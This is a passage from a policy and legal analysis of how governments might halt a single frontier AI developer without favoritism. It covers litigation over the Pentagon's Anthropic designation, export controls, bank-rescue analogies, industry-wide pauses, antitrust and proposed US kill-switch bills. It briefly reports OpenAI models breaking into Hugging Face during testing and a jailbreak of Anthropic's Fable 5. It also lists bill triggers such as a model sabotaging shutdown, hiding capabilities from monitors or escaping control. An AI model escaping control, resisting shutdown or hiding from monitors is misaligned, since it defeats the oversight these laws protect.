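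Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which the ruling allows. It doesn't explain why a defense contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work, and the government conceded that no statute authorized that part of Hegseth's announcement.

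The D.C. Circuit deferred to the government much more from the start. When it refused in April to pause the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

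The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. Anthropic is easier to describe as a "person" who might manipulate a product than as an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a narrower measure than the government-wide ban and the contractor ban. But the two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether officials were retaliating, even though they were considering the same dispute.

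Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

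The government had appealed the March injunction in California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too. For now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems, even though Anthropic won in California. Officials who can use two statutes need to win under only one. A government that lost a case over a halt might likewise reissue the order under another power.

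### How much the California ruling would help against a halt

Anthropic won in California largely because officials had aired their grievances publicly. Lin contrasted its case with *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), in which the appeals court above hers rejected a retaliation claim against an executive order. The order itself contained no hostile language and had a legitimate national security basis, so hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points were not enough to support the claim.

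The June letter to Anthropic resembles that executive order more than Hegseth's post. No known part of it criticizes the company's views, and officials could point to Amazon's jailbreak and Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model. A court following the D.C. Circuit might treat that refusal as conduct, as that court did with the refusal of contract terms. The Pentagon quarrel would still be useful evidence of motive, but probably not enough to win on its own.

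Lin's ruling on notice might help a developer more. She held that the government must normally give a domestic company its unclassified reasons and a chance to answer before labeling it a security risk, unless there is real urgency. An overseer would say that a dangerous model on public sale is urgent, and would often be right. Even if the developer won this argument, the court might not lift the halt immediately. In August, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had failed to give the Chinese company Hesai proper notice before labeling it a "Chinese military company". The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place meanwhile.

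An injunction could also come too late to help the developer. Anthropic sued ten days after the February announcements and got its injunction 17 days later, which is quick for a federal court. At that pace, a developer under a 19-day halt like the one in June would get its injunction eight days after the halt ended. It would lose customers in the meantime and probably couldn't recover the lost revenue, because the federal government is generally immune from damages claims over such decisions.

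Courts usually dismiss a case once the government withdraws the order, although they may continue if the government could easily act again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the June controls, which would have helped Anthropic argue for continuing a case. Still, most halted developers would probably negotiate, as Anthropic did in June.

### Why courts rarely review a decision to spare a rival

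A developer has even less chance of getting a court to examine why officials left its competitor alone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from giving lethal injections of drugs it had not approved for that use, and the agency declined. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, because agencies must choose where to use limited resources and an agency that does nothing isn't coercing anyone.

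Congress can overcome this presumption by specifying when an agency must act. A court might also step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Neither exception would have helped Anthropic in July, because export law leaves the choice of targets largely to the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not have made a court decide whether officials were right merely to monitor OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

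The halted developer can still point to its rival's treatment when it sues over its own order, but the court can offer only a limited remedy. Suppose two developers' models have the same dangerous flaw, and the overseer halts one and spares the other for improper reasons. If the halted developer wins, the court lifts its halt and both flawed models are on the market, which a judge who takes the danger seriously will be reluctant to allow. If the judge upholds the halt, the favored developer keeps its advantage. Neither outcome stops the favored developer's model, so a lawsuit is least useful when the halt was justified but the overseer improperly spared a rival.

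### Did export-control law cover the June restriction?

No court is known to have ruled on the June letter before Lutnick lifted the controls, so the dispute over his authority remains open. The simplest objection is that Anthropic was not exporting anything, because the model stayed on the company's servers while customers sent it requests and received answers. The Commerce Department's earlier advice on cloud software supports this objection.

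The government's best argument is that ordinary cloud software doesn't give its users controlled technology, whereas a model that writes working attack code on request might, because its answers cross the border even if the model doesn't. This is a reasonable argument for controlling dangerous answers, but it is weaker for a letter that also covered harmless ones. The 2018 export act also lets the department restrict Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services even without an export, but that was not one of the two legal grounds Mayer Brown identified in the letter.

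The first of those grounds, the power over emerging technologies, has a procedural problem. The act requires officials to identify such technologies through an interagency process that includes public notice and comment, and the June letter had no interagency review. The government can reply that the act also allows interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required, which is what Lutnick did. But the act provides those controls for technologies that officials have already identified, so the government would still have to show that it had identified this one properly.

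The second ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, is stronger. The rule concerns countries such as China and Russia, but officials could defend a worldwide restriction by arguing that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere without Anthropic noticing. That argument explains why the letter covered foreign customers in friendly countries better than it explains the restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company knew.

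Even a good legal argument might not have won in court. Congress exempted decisions under the export act from review for arbitrariness, so a developer must show that the department plainly exceeded its powers and broke a clear, mandatory prohibition. The D.C. Circuit applied that standard in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), and the company, a Chinese textile maker on a US trade blacklist, lost its bid for an injunction. A challenge based on a debatable reading of the word "export" probably would not meet the standard either. Anthropic could still have made constitutional claims, but a retaliation claim would have required proof of motive.

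### Review in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission must normally hear the developer first and give reasons. The developer can then go to the EU's General Court. Equal treatment is a legal principle there, so a complaint that a rival was spared would have a stronger starting point than in the United States.

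But EU courts have long held that nobody can claim a favor because someone else received it unlawfully. If the Commission halted one dangerous model and wrongly spared another, the first developer could not escape the halt by pointing to the second. It would also struggle to get the order suspended during the case, because judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable. The AI Act does not cover national security, which member states handle under their own laws.

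British courts can overturn irrational or unfair decisions, but the UK Supreme Court declined to make equal treatment a separate ground of review in *R (Gallaher) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018). The competition regulator had refunded one company's fine because of a mistaken assurance, then refused refunds to others that had settled in the same investigation. The court held that the regulator did not have to repeat its mistake.

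British judges are more willing than American ones to review a decision not to act. In 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reviewed the Serious Fraud Office's decision to drop a bribery investigation into the arms maker BAE Systems. Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism if the investigation continued. The Lords upheld the decision. A British developer might therefore get a hearing on why officials had spared its rival, but it would probably lose if the officials cited national security.

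## Does acting on every firm at once prevent favoritism?

Courts rarely ask why officials spared a rival, so another remedy is to remove the officials' choice. If officials must help or stop all comparable firms together, they can't favor one over another. Congress applied this idea to emergency lending after 2008, and a pause binding every frontier developer would apply it to AI.

### The end of loans to single firms

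The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewrote section 13(3) so that the Fed could no longer lend to one chosen firm. Alvarez, Schaffer and colleagues (2015) told the Federal Reserve Board in *Final amendments to the emergency lending provisions to implement the Dodd-Frank Act* that the Fed could now lend only to provide liquidity to the markets, through a program with "broad-based eligibility". The Act also ruled out programs built to take assets off a single company's balance sheet, as Maiden Lane LLC had done for Bear Stearns.

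Congress did not specify how many firms a program had to cover to count as broad. The Fed's first draft of a rule, in 2013, was so vague that critics thought a program for two firms might qualify, according to Federal Financial Analytics' *Fed Bows to Criticism Over Emergency Lending Rule*. Officials could then have rescued one firm and included a second only to make the program look broad. The final rule, which the Federal Reserve (2015) adopted on 30 November 2015, requires at least five eligible firms and forbids programs designed to aid "any number of failing firms". Without the ban, officials could have written eligibility terms to fit one failing insurer and four healthy ones that did not want to borrow.

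The rule also bars insolvent borrowers. JD Supra's *Federal Reserve Announces Final Rule on Emergency Lending* explains that a firm counts as insolvent if it has failed to pay undisputed debts on time in the previous 90 days, or if the Board or the lending Reserve Bank judges it insolvent. Some commenters worried that a solvent firm could borrow and pass the money to an insolvent one (Federal Reserve, 2015). They had reason to worry, because the Fed had sent the first Bear Stearns loan through JPMorgan Chase.

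| Action in 2008 | Would the 2015 rule allow it? |
|---|---|
| Bridge loan to Bear Stearns and loan to Maiden Lane LLC | No, because both were for one firm |
| Credit line for AIG | No, for the same reason |
| The PDCF, the overnight lending program for securities dealers | Yes, with the Treasury Secretary's approval |
| PDCF loans to Lehman's brokerage | Yes, if the Fed judged the brokerage solvent |

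The rule makes it unlawful to rescue a single firm, so a chief executive has less to gain from knowing the president of the New York Fed. Officials also can't set special terms for one company, as they did when they took a 79.9 percent stake in AIG.

But officials can still favor a firm in how they run a broad program. The PDCF was open to all the large dealers in 2008, yet the Fed restricted Lehman's use of it more than Goldman Sachs's or Morgan Stanley's. The five-firm test would not have prevented this, because it only covers who may apply.

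Some members of Congress thought the rule too weak for a different reason. Representative Jeb Hensarling, then chair of the House Financial Services Committee, said it was "leaving the door wide open to future taxpayer-funded bailouts", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*. Senators David Vitter and Elizabeth Warren had proposed stricter limits. Fed Chair Janet Yellen defended emergency lending as necessary in a crisis.

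In *Firefighting* (2019), Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson argue that Congress went too far when it took away powers that had helped stop the panic of 2008. A crisis often begins at one firm, before markets are bad enough to justify a program for everyone. For example, offering AIG's credit line to four other insurers as well would have added nothing to the rescue.

The three former officials' argument isn't wrong just because they were defending discretion they had used themselves. A better reply is that Dodd-Frank also created a procedure for winding up a large failing financial firm, much like the one Baxter had wanted for AIG. Officials still single out a firm under this procedure, but its shareholders and creditors bear the losses. The three men saw value in the procedure but doubted it would be enough in a general panic, when imposing losses on one firm's creditors can frighten other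 firms' creditors.

### Which bank failures counted in March 2023

Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. On Sunday 12 March, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and roughly nine-tenths of deposits at these two were uninsured. That Sunday evening, officials announced one measure for all banks and another for only these two.

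The general measure was the Bank Term Funding Program, which the Fed created under section 13(3). Any federally insured bank could borrow for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities, which the Fed counted at face value. A bank could borrow $100 million against bonds with that face value even if rising interest rates had cut their market price to $80 million. Lending peaked at about $168 billion.

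Thousands of banks were eligible, so the program easily passed the five-firm test. But the same terms helped some banks much more than others, as with the equal treatment of AIG's counterparties. A bank that had lost money on government bonds could borrow more than the bonds were worth, while a bank that had lost money on office buildings got no such help.

The selective measure protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including the uninsured. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, must normally handle a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least, which often leaves uninsured depositors with losses. A 1991 exception applies if two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President, conclude that the cheapest method would seriously harm financial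 stability. Dodd-Frank's breadth requirement does not cover this exception because the money does not come from a section 13(3) loan.

At a Senate hearing on 16 March, James Lankford of Oklahoma asked Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, whether depositors at every community bank in the state would get the same protection. Yellen said they would only if the two boards and the Treasury Secretary found that failing to protect them would create systemic risk. Lankford objected that this encouraged large depositors to move their money to the government's "preferred banks". Yellen denied that the government was encouraging this, and Lankford answered that it was already happening.

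Lankford was right that depositors were moving money. Small banks lost more than $100 billion of deposits in the week of the failures, according to the Fed's figures. But that week ended before the hearing, and depositors had many other reasons to be afraid. A few days later, Yellen widened the offer by telling a bankers' conference that similar protection could be justified for smaller banks if runs on them threatened to spread, but she did not promise it.

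The condition's effect was clear in October 2024, when the First National Bank of Lindsay, in Oklahoma, failed with about $7 million of uninsured deposits. The FDIC at first paid those depositors only half of their uninsured money. Regulators had found signs of fraud, and the failure of a bank with about $100 million of assets was not going to start a national panic. These facts justify the difference in treatment if the purpose is to protect the financial system. But a small business that kept its payroll money in Lindsay had been no more careless than a technology company that kept its in California.

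So officials now decided which failures counted as systemic, rather than naming a firm to rescue. That is an improvement, because several bodies have to agree and apply a stated test. However, the test favors large banks even if nobody involved is biased. Officials partly made up for this by recovering the cost through a special charge on about 110 banking groups with large uninsured deposits, while community banks paid nothing.

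Regulators were also accused of punishing a bank they closed the same weekend. Barney Frank, the former chairman who had helped OneUnited and for whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, was a director of Signature Bank, which was prominent in the cryptocurrency business. Frank said regulators had closed the bank to send a message against cryptocurrency. New York's regulator denied this and said the bank had failed to provide reliable data. The program open to every bank did not settle the dispute, because regulators had still decided individually which banks to close.

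### The case for stopping every frontier developer

Justice Robert Jackson gave the classic argument for general rules in *Railway Express Agency v. New York* (1949). New York City had banned advertisements on trucks unless they were for the truck owner's own business. The Supreme Court upheld the ban. Jackson agreed with the result but warned that officials who can pick a few targets escape the political backlash they would face if they imposed the same burden on everyone. Similarly, an AI overseer could halt one unpopular developer with little backlash, but would need good evidence to halt all of them.

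A general pause also removes the main commercial reason to lobby for a halt, since no firm can use the time to pull ahead of its rivals. In the earlier example of a race, two developers that both stopped would still be level when they resumed.

The safety argument for acting on every firm at once is that some dangers come from how the whole industry builds AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) points out that AI systems increasingly help build their successors and that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Amodei also reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Stopping only OpenAI would not deal with a problem its competitors share.

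A developer that slows down alone also loses customers and researchers to those that don't. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A rule that binds every developer lets each one slow down, as it might already prefer to, without losing customers and researchers to the others.

People who support general limits disagree about how strict they should be. Amodei wants developers to advance more slowly, with time for outside evaluators to check their safeguards, and calls a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Senator Sanders's much stricter bill would permanently ban AI far more capable than people and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

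### How a general pause can still pick winners

A general pause would punish developers that did nothing wrong. It would also give them less reason to spend money on safeguards in future, because good conduct would not let them keep operating.

The wording of a pause can also affect which firms it favors, even if its length stays the same. A ban on training any new model keeps the leader ahead and still selling the best model. A ceiling at the level of today's best model lets the other firms catch up while the leader waits.

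The best-known proposal for a pause set a ceiling on how powerful new systems could be. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and its competitors could have kept training models up to that level, so the pause would have applied to everyone but held OpenAI back the most. Elon Musk signed the letter while setting up xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. He had warned about AI for years, so this doesn't prove a selfish motive, but signing served his business interests as well as his stated concerns.

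Most proposals also need a threshold, so that students and small companies can carry on. One common measure is the amount of computation used to train a model. A rough estimate is:

*training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on 50 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If a second developer used better data to reach the same ability with a model of the same size and half as many tokens, training would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then cover only the first developer's model, although the two would be equally dangerous. As methods improve, more models of a given ability fall below the threshold, which helps companies that arrive later.

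A revenue threshold has the opposite aim, to spare small firms the cost of complying. If the required testing costs $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion of revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on testing, while one with $500 million would spend 10 percent. Exempting smaller firms stops an incumbent from using the testing rule to keep them out. But the threshold also exempts a start-up that has billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale yet. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosures, combines the two measures. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

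| General rule | Who tends to gain | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train a new model | The current leader | Followers |
| Nobody may go beyond today's best model | Followers | The current leader |
| New models above a computing threshold need approval, but existing ones do not | Companies with large models already on sale | Newcomers that need a large model to compete |
| Only companies above a revenue threshold have to comply | Start-ups, including rich ones | Incumbents |

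The third rule is the most dangerous for competition because it looks neutral but protects the firms that entered the market first. It would work somewhat like the airline regulation Stigler described.

A national pause also does not cover developers abroad. A US order would not have stopped work on Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that Anthropic compared with Fable 5. Amodei regards this as a reason to slow down rather than stop, and to seek an agreement with China. A pause would not recall models that people have already downloaded, and it might not bind a government's own military projects. If a government exempted one contractor's military work, that contractor could keep improving its models while its competitors waited.

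Applying the five-firm test from lending to AI halts would make matters worse. Few companies build frontier models, and the first to reach a dangerous ability will usually be the only one with it for a while. If every halt had to cover at least five developers, the overseer would have to stop four safer companies as well or wait for them to become dangerous too.

### The argument over a coordinated slowdown

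Developers can also try to agree on a pace among themselves. Amodei's September essay proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. The obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly supported the proposals the same day.

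Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had already tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to defense legislation. But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from the antitrust laws.

The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by leading companies to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption, unlike the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and permission to agree on limits.

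The administration's best argument is that an agreement on pace would let a few incumbents decide how fast the market moves. They could set the limit just below what a rising competitor was about to release, or use safety standards that suited their own methods. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. Amodei promises in his essay that coordination would avoid "sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a critic would expect the leading firm to want.

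President Trump objected instead that regulation could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and wondered why their leaders were asking for it. His objection is hard to reconcile with the other officials' objection, since a rule that bankrupts the leading companies would not protect them from competition. The two are easier to reconcile if Trump was talking about strict government regulation and the other officials about private agreements.

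The companies' best answer is that antitrust law punishes them for solving a problem that none of them can solve alone. Permission to discuss test results and dangerous incidents would not let them fix prices or divide up customers. Altman weakened this argument by saying OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting the work. But he was referring to safety work in general, and an agreement to limit the speed of progress carries greater legal risk.

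That risk became real on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Musk's Grok models. The subscribers argue that the companies had already agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and that the companies are free to ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

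The subscribers have a good precedent in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An agreement among AI developers to improve their models more slowly would face a similar objection.

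The subscribers' evidence of an agreement is much weaker. A company can publicly praise a competitor's essay without promising to follow it, and courts require more than parallel behavior to prove an agreement. Antitrust law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. The subscribers would have to show that the companies made commitments to each other and that subscribers lost something as a result.

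Other critics of the companies would still let them discuss safety with one another. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but propose a way to structure safety talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether safety coordination needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would make government lawsuits less likely, but customers could still sue, and that is the best reason for companies to want a law.

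On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

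The accord avoids much of the antitrust problem because each company checks itself and the companies make no agreement about how fast to develop AI. It treats the signatories alike but doesn't change the pace of the race. Trump said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord, so the companies would have a say in the choice.

### When a general rule beats a targeted one

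The choice depends mainly on how likely other developers are to share the danger. Suppose an overseer has found a serious flaw in one model and has to decide whether to halt a second developer before testing its model. Leaving aside the risk of favoritism, the second halt is worthwhile if:

*chance that the second model has the flaw × harm if it keeps running > cost of halting it*

If the harm would be $10 billion and the halt would cost $1 billion, the chance of harm has to be more than 10 percent to justify the halt. A flaw in a training method that every company uses would probably meet this threshold. The theft of one company's model would not justify halting its competitors, because it doesn't make their models more dangerous.

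By this measure, the break-in at Hugging Face was a better occasion for a general rule than the jailbreak of Fable 5. Amodei's account suggests that other developers had similar failures during testing, so it would have made sense to require stronger test environments for all of them. The jailbreak was also partly a shared problem, but it did too little harm to justify halting even one developer. Officials had a stronger concern about the hacking ability of Anthropic's models, and a targeted measure was the right response to that if no other company's models had matched that ability.

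A targeted halt also suits an emergency, because general rules take time to write. After Dodd-Frank, the Fed took more than five years to decide that an emergency lending program must be open to at least five firms. If a dangerous model is already on sale, an overseer can't spend months deciding where to set a threshold. Dangers that build gradually, such as AI systems taking over more of AI research, leave time to set a limit before anyone knows which company will reach it first.

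The risk of favoritism is a reason to prefer a general rule, even if it has some extra drawbacks. If officials have recently quarreled with one developer, other companies and the public have good reason to distrust an order that stops only that developer. A rule that also binds companies the officials favor is easier to trust, provided that its threshold, exemptions and treatment of existing models do not let those companies continue.

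## Which safeguards would constrain a halt on a single developer?

An overseer will sometimes need to halt one developer alone, so protection against favoritism has to come from the rules for ordering a halt. The United States has few such rules. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued after the June order that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would set some rules, but neither had become law by late November.

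### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security halt a model, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

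The bill covers an AI system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The secretary must update these definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, and may consider any factor he or she thinks relevant. The secretary could use an update to include one firm or exclude another, but only through a public rule.

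The secretary can act only after a "covered incident", meaning that one of these has happened outside structured testing:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
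- It escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The sponsors say the bill addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the danger from Anthropic's models, for which the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026)). The bill's text fits neither case well. Amazon's researchers showed what Fable 5 could do for a hacker, but they were testing it and nobody was hurt. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model. The department could reply that a model is no longer in a test once it enters another company's systems, but OpenAI could reasonably dispute that.

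The fourth trigger has the opposite problem, because it sets no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that deletes a file its user told it to keep has arguably pursued an unintended goal. If most frontier models occasionally do something like this, the secretary could find a covered incident at any developer he or she wanted to halt.

Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and can range from suspending particular accounts to shutting the model down. A court could use the proportionality requirement to strike down a full shutdown ordered over a minor incident. But the bill sets no expiry date for the order and does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed.

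The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider the order, and the secretary then has five days to answer. The order stays in force while the secretary reconsiders it. If the secretary does not reply, the request fails, so the secretary can refuse it without giving a reason. The developer can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a developer earning $500 million a year. A developer earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would lose more revenue by obeying a shutdown than it would pay in fines for defying it. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, but the fine alone would deter small developers much more than large ones.

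The bill would require every covered developer to report incidents within 15 days, so the department could compare a halted firm's record with its rivals'. But the department would not have to make that comparison, and the public could not get the reports through freedom of information requests. The secretary would have to tell Congress which developer was halted and why, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

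The bill could force even an honest secretary to treat similar firms differently, because an order can go only to the company that had the incident. If investigators find the same fault in a rival's model before it causes an incident, the bill gives the secretary no power to halt the rival.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has more safeguards. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, and a change would take at least 180 days to apply, which would make it hard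 to change the threshold quickly to single out one firm.

The secretary can act before any harm occurs, but must first find an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make or release a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

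The bill excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the source is not an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic's argument in June that rival models could find the same vulnerabilities would therefore not have met the exclusion. This limit is reasonable, because otherwise the first dangerous model on the market would excuse every later one. But it makes the treatment of rivals more important, and the bill does not require the secretary to explain that treatment.

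An order would go through two stages:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the secretary needs | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons |
| Notice to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | A hearing first, if the developer asks for one within 10 days of the provisional order |
| Longest duration | 45 days | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
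| Review by a court | Almost none until a final order | Yes, in the federal district court in Washington |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions |

Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. At the hearing, the secretary has to show the developer all the information behind the order, which would normally reveal any complaint from a competitor. Congress would receive every order within three days.

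The delay before a court can review the order is the bill's worst feature for a disfavored developer. The secretary can take 30 days to decide after the hearing request, so a halt as short as the 19-day one in June could end before a court could review it. An exception lets developers challenge the law itself as unconstitutional, but it does not clearly cover a claim that officials issued one order to punish a company's speech. Courts are, however, reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

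Its best feature is a clause making it the only way any federal official, including the President, can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who lost in court could not try again under another statute for the same reason. They could still give a different reason, such as the risk of a model reaching a foreign military, which was one of the grounds in the June letter.

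The bill's rules for outside verifiers come closest to a check on rivals spared from a halt. Developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire a verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). If the secretary spared a favored developer, the department might have a warning about that developer on file. But the secretary could ignore the warning without explaining why to the developer's rivals, the public or Congress.

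The emergency power may still change. In November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill but not its text. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate power to block unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. They had published no text when Stan (2026) summarized the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

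### Powers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU AI Act's timetable, the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or recall a model. It may first hold a private "structured dialogue" with the developer and can make any promises the developer offers legally binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no expiry date for a restriction and exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

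Britain has no comparable power. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an AI emergency (UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on it with Sobel. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports a similar proposal in the House of Lords from the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones.

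A power over data centres would be a blunt way to halt a single developer. A single data centre can serve many companies, so closing it could stop firms that had nothing to do with the emergency. The power would also not cover a developer that served British customers from computers abroad.

The government rejected the idea in September, roughly because of that second problem. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model stayed available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a month later the government proposed its own clause, giving it very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Officials could still use that discretion to single out a firm by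 testing it harder than its rivals.

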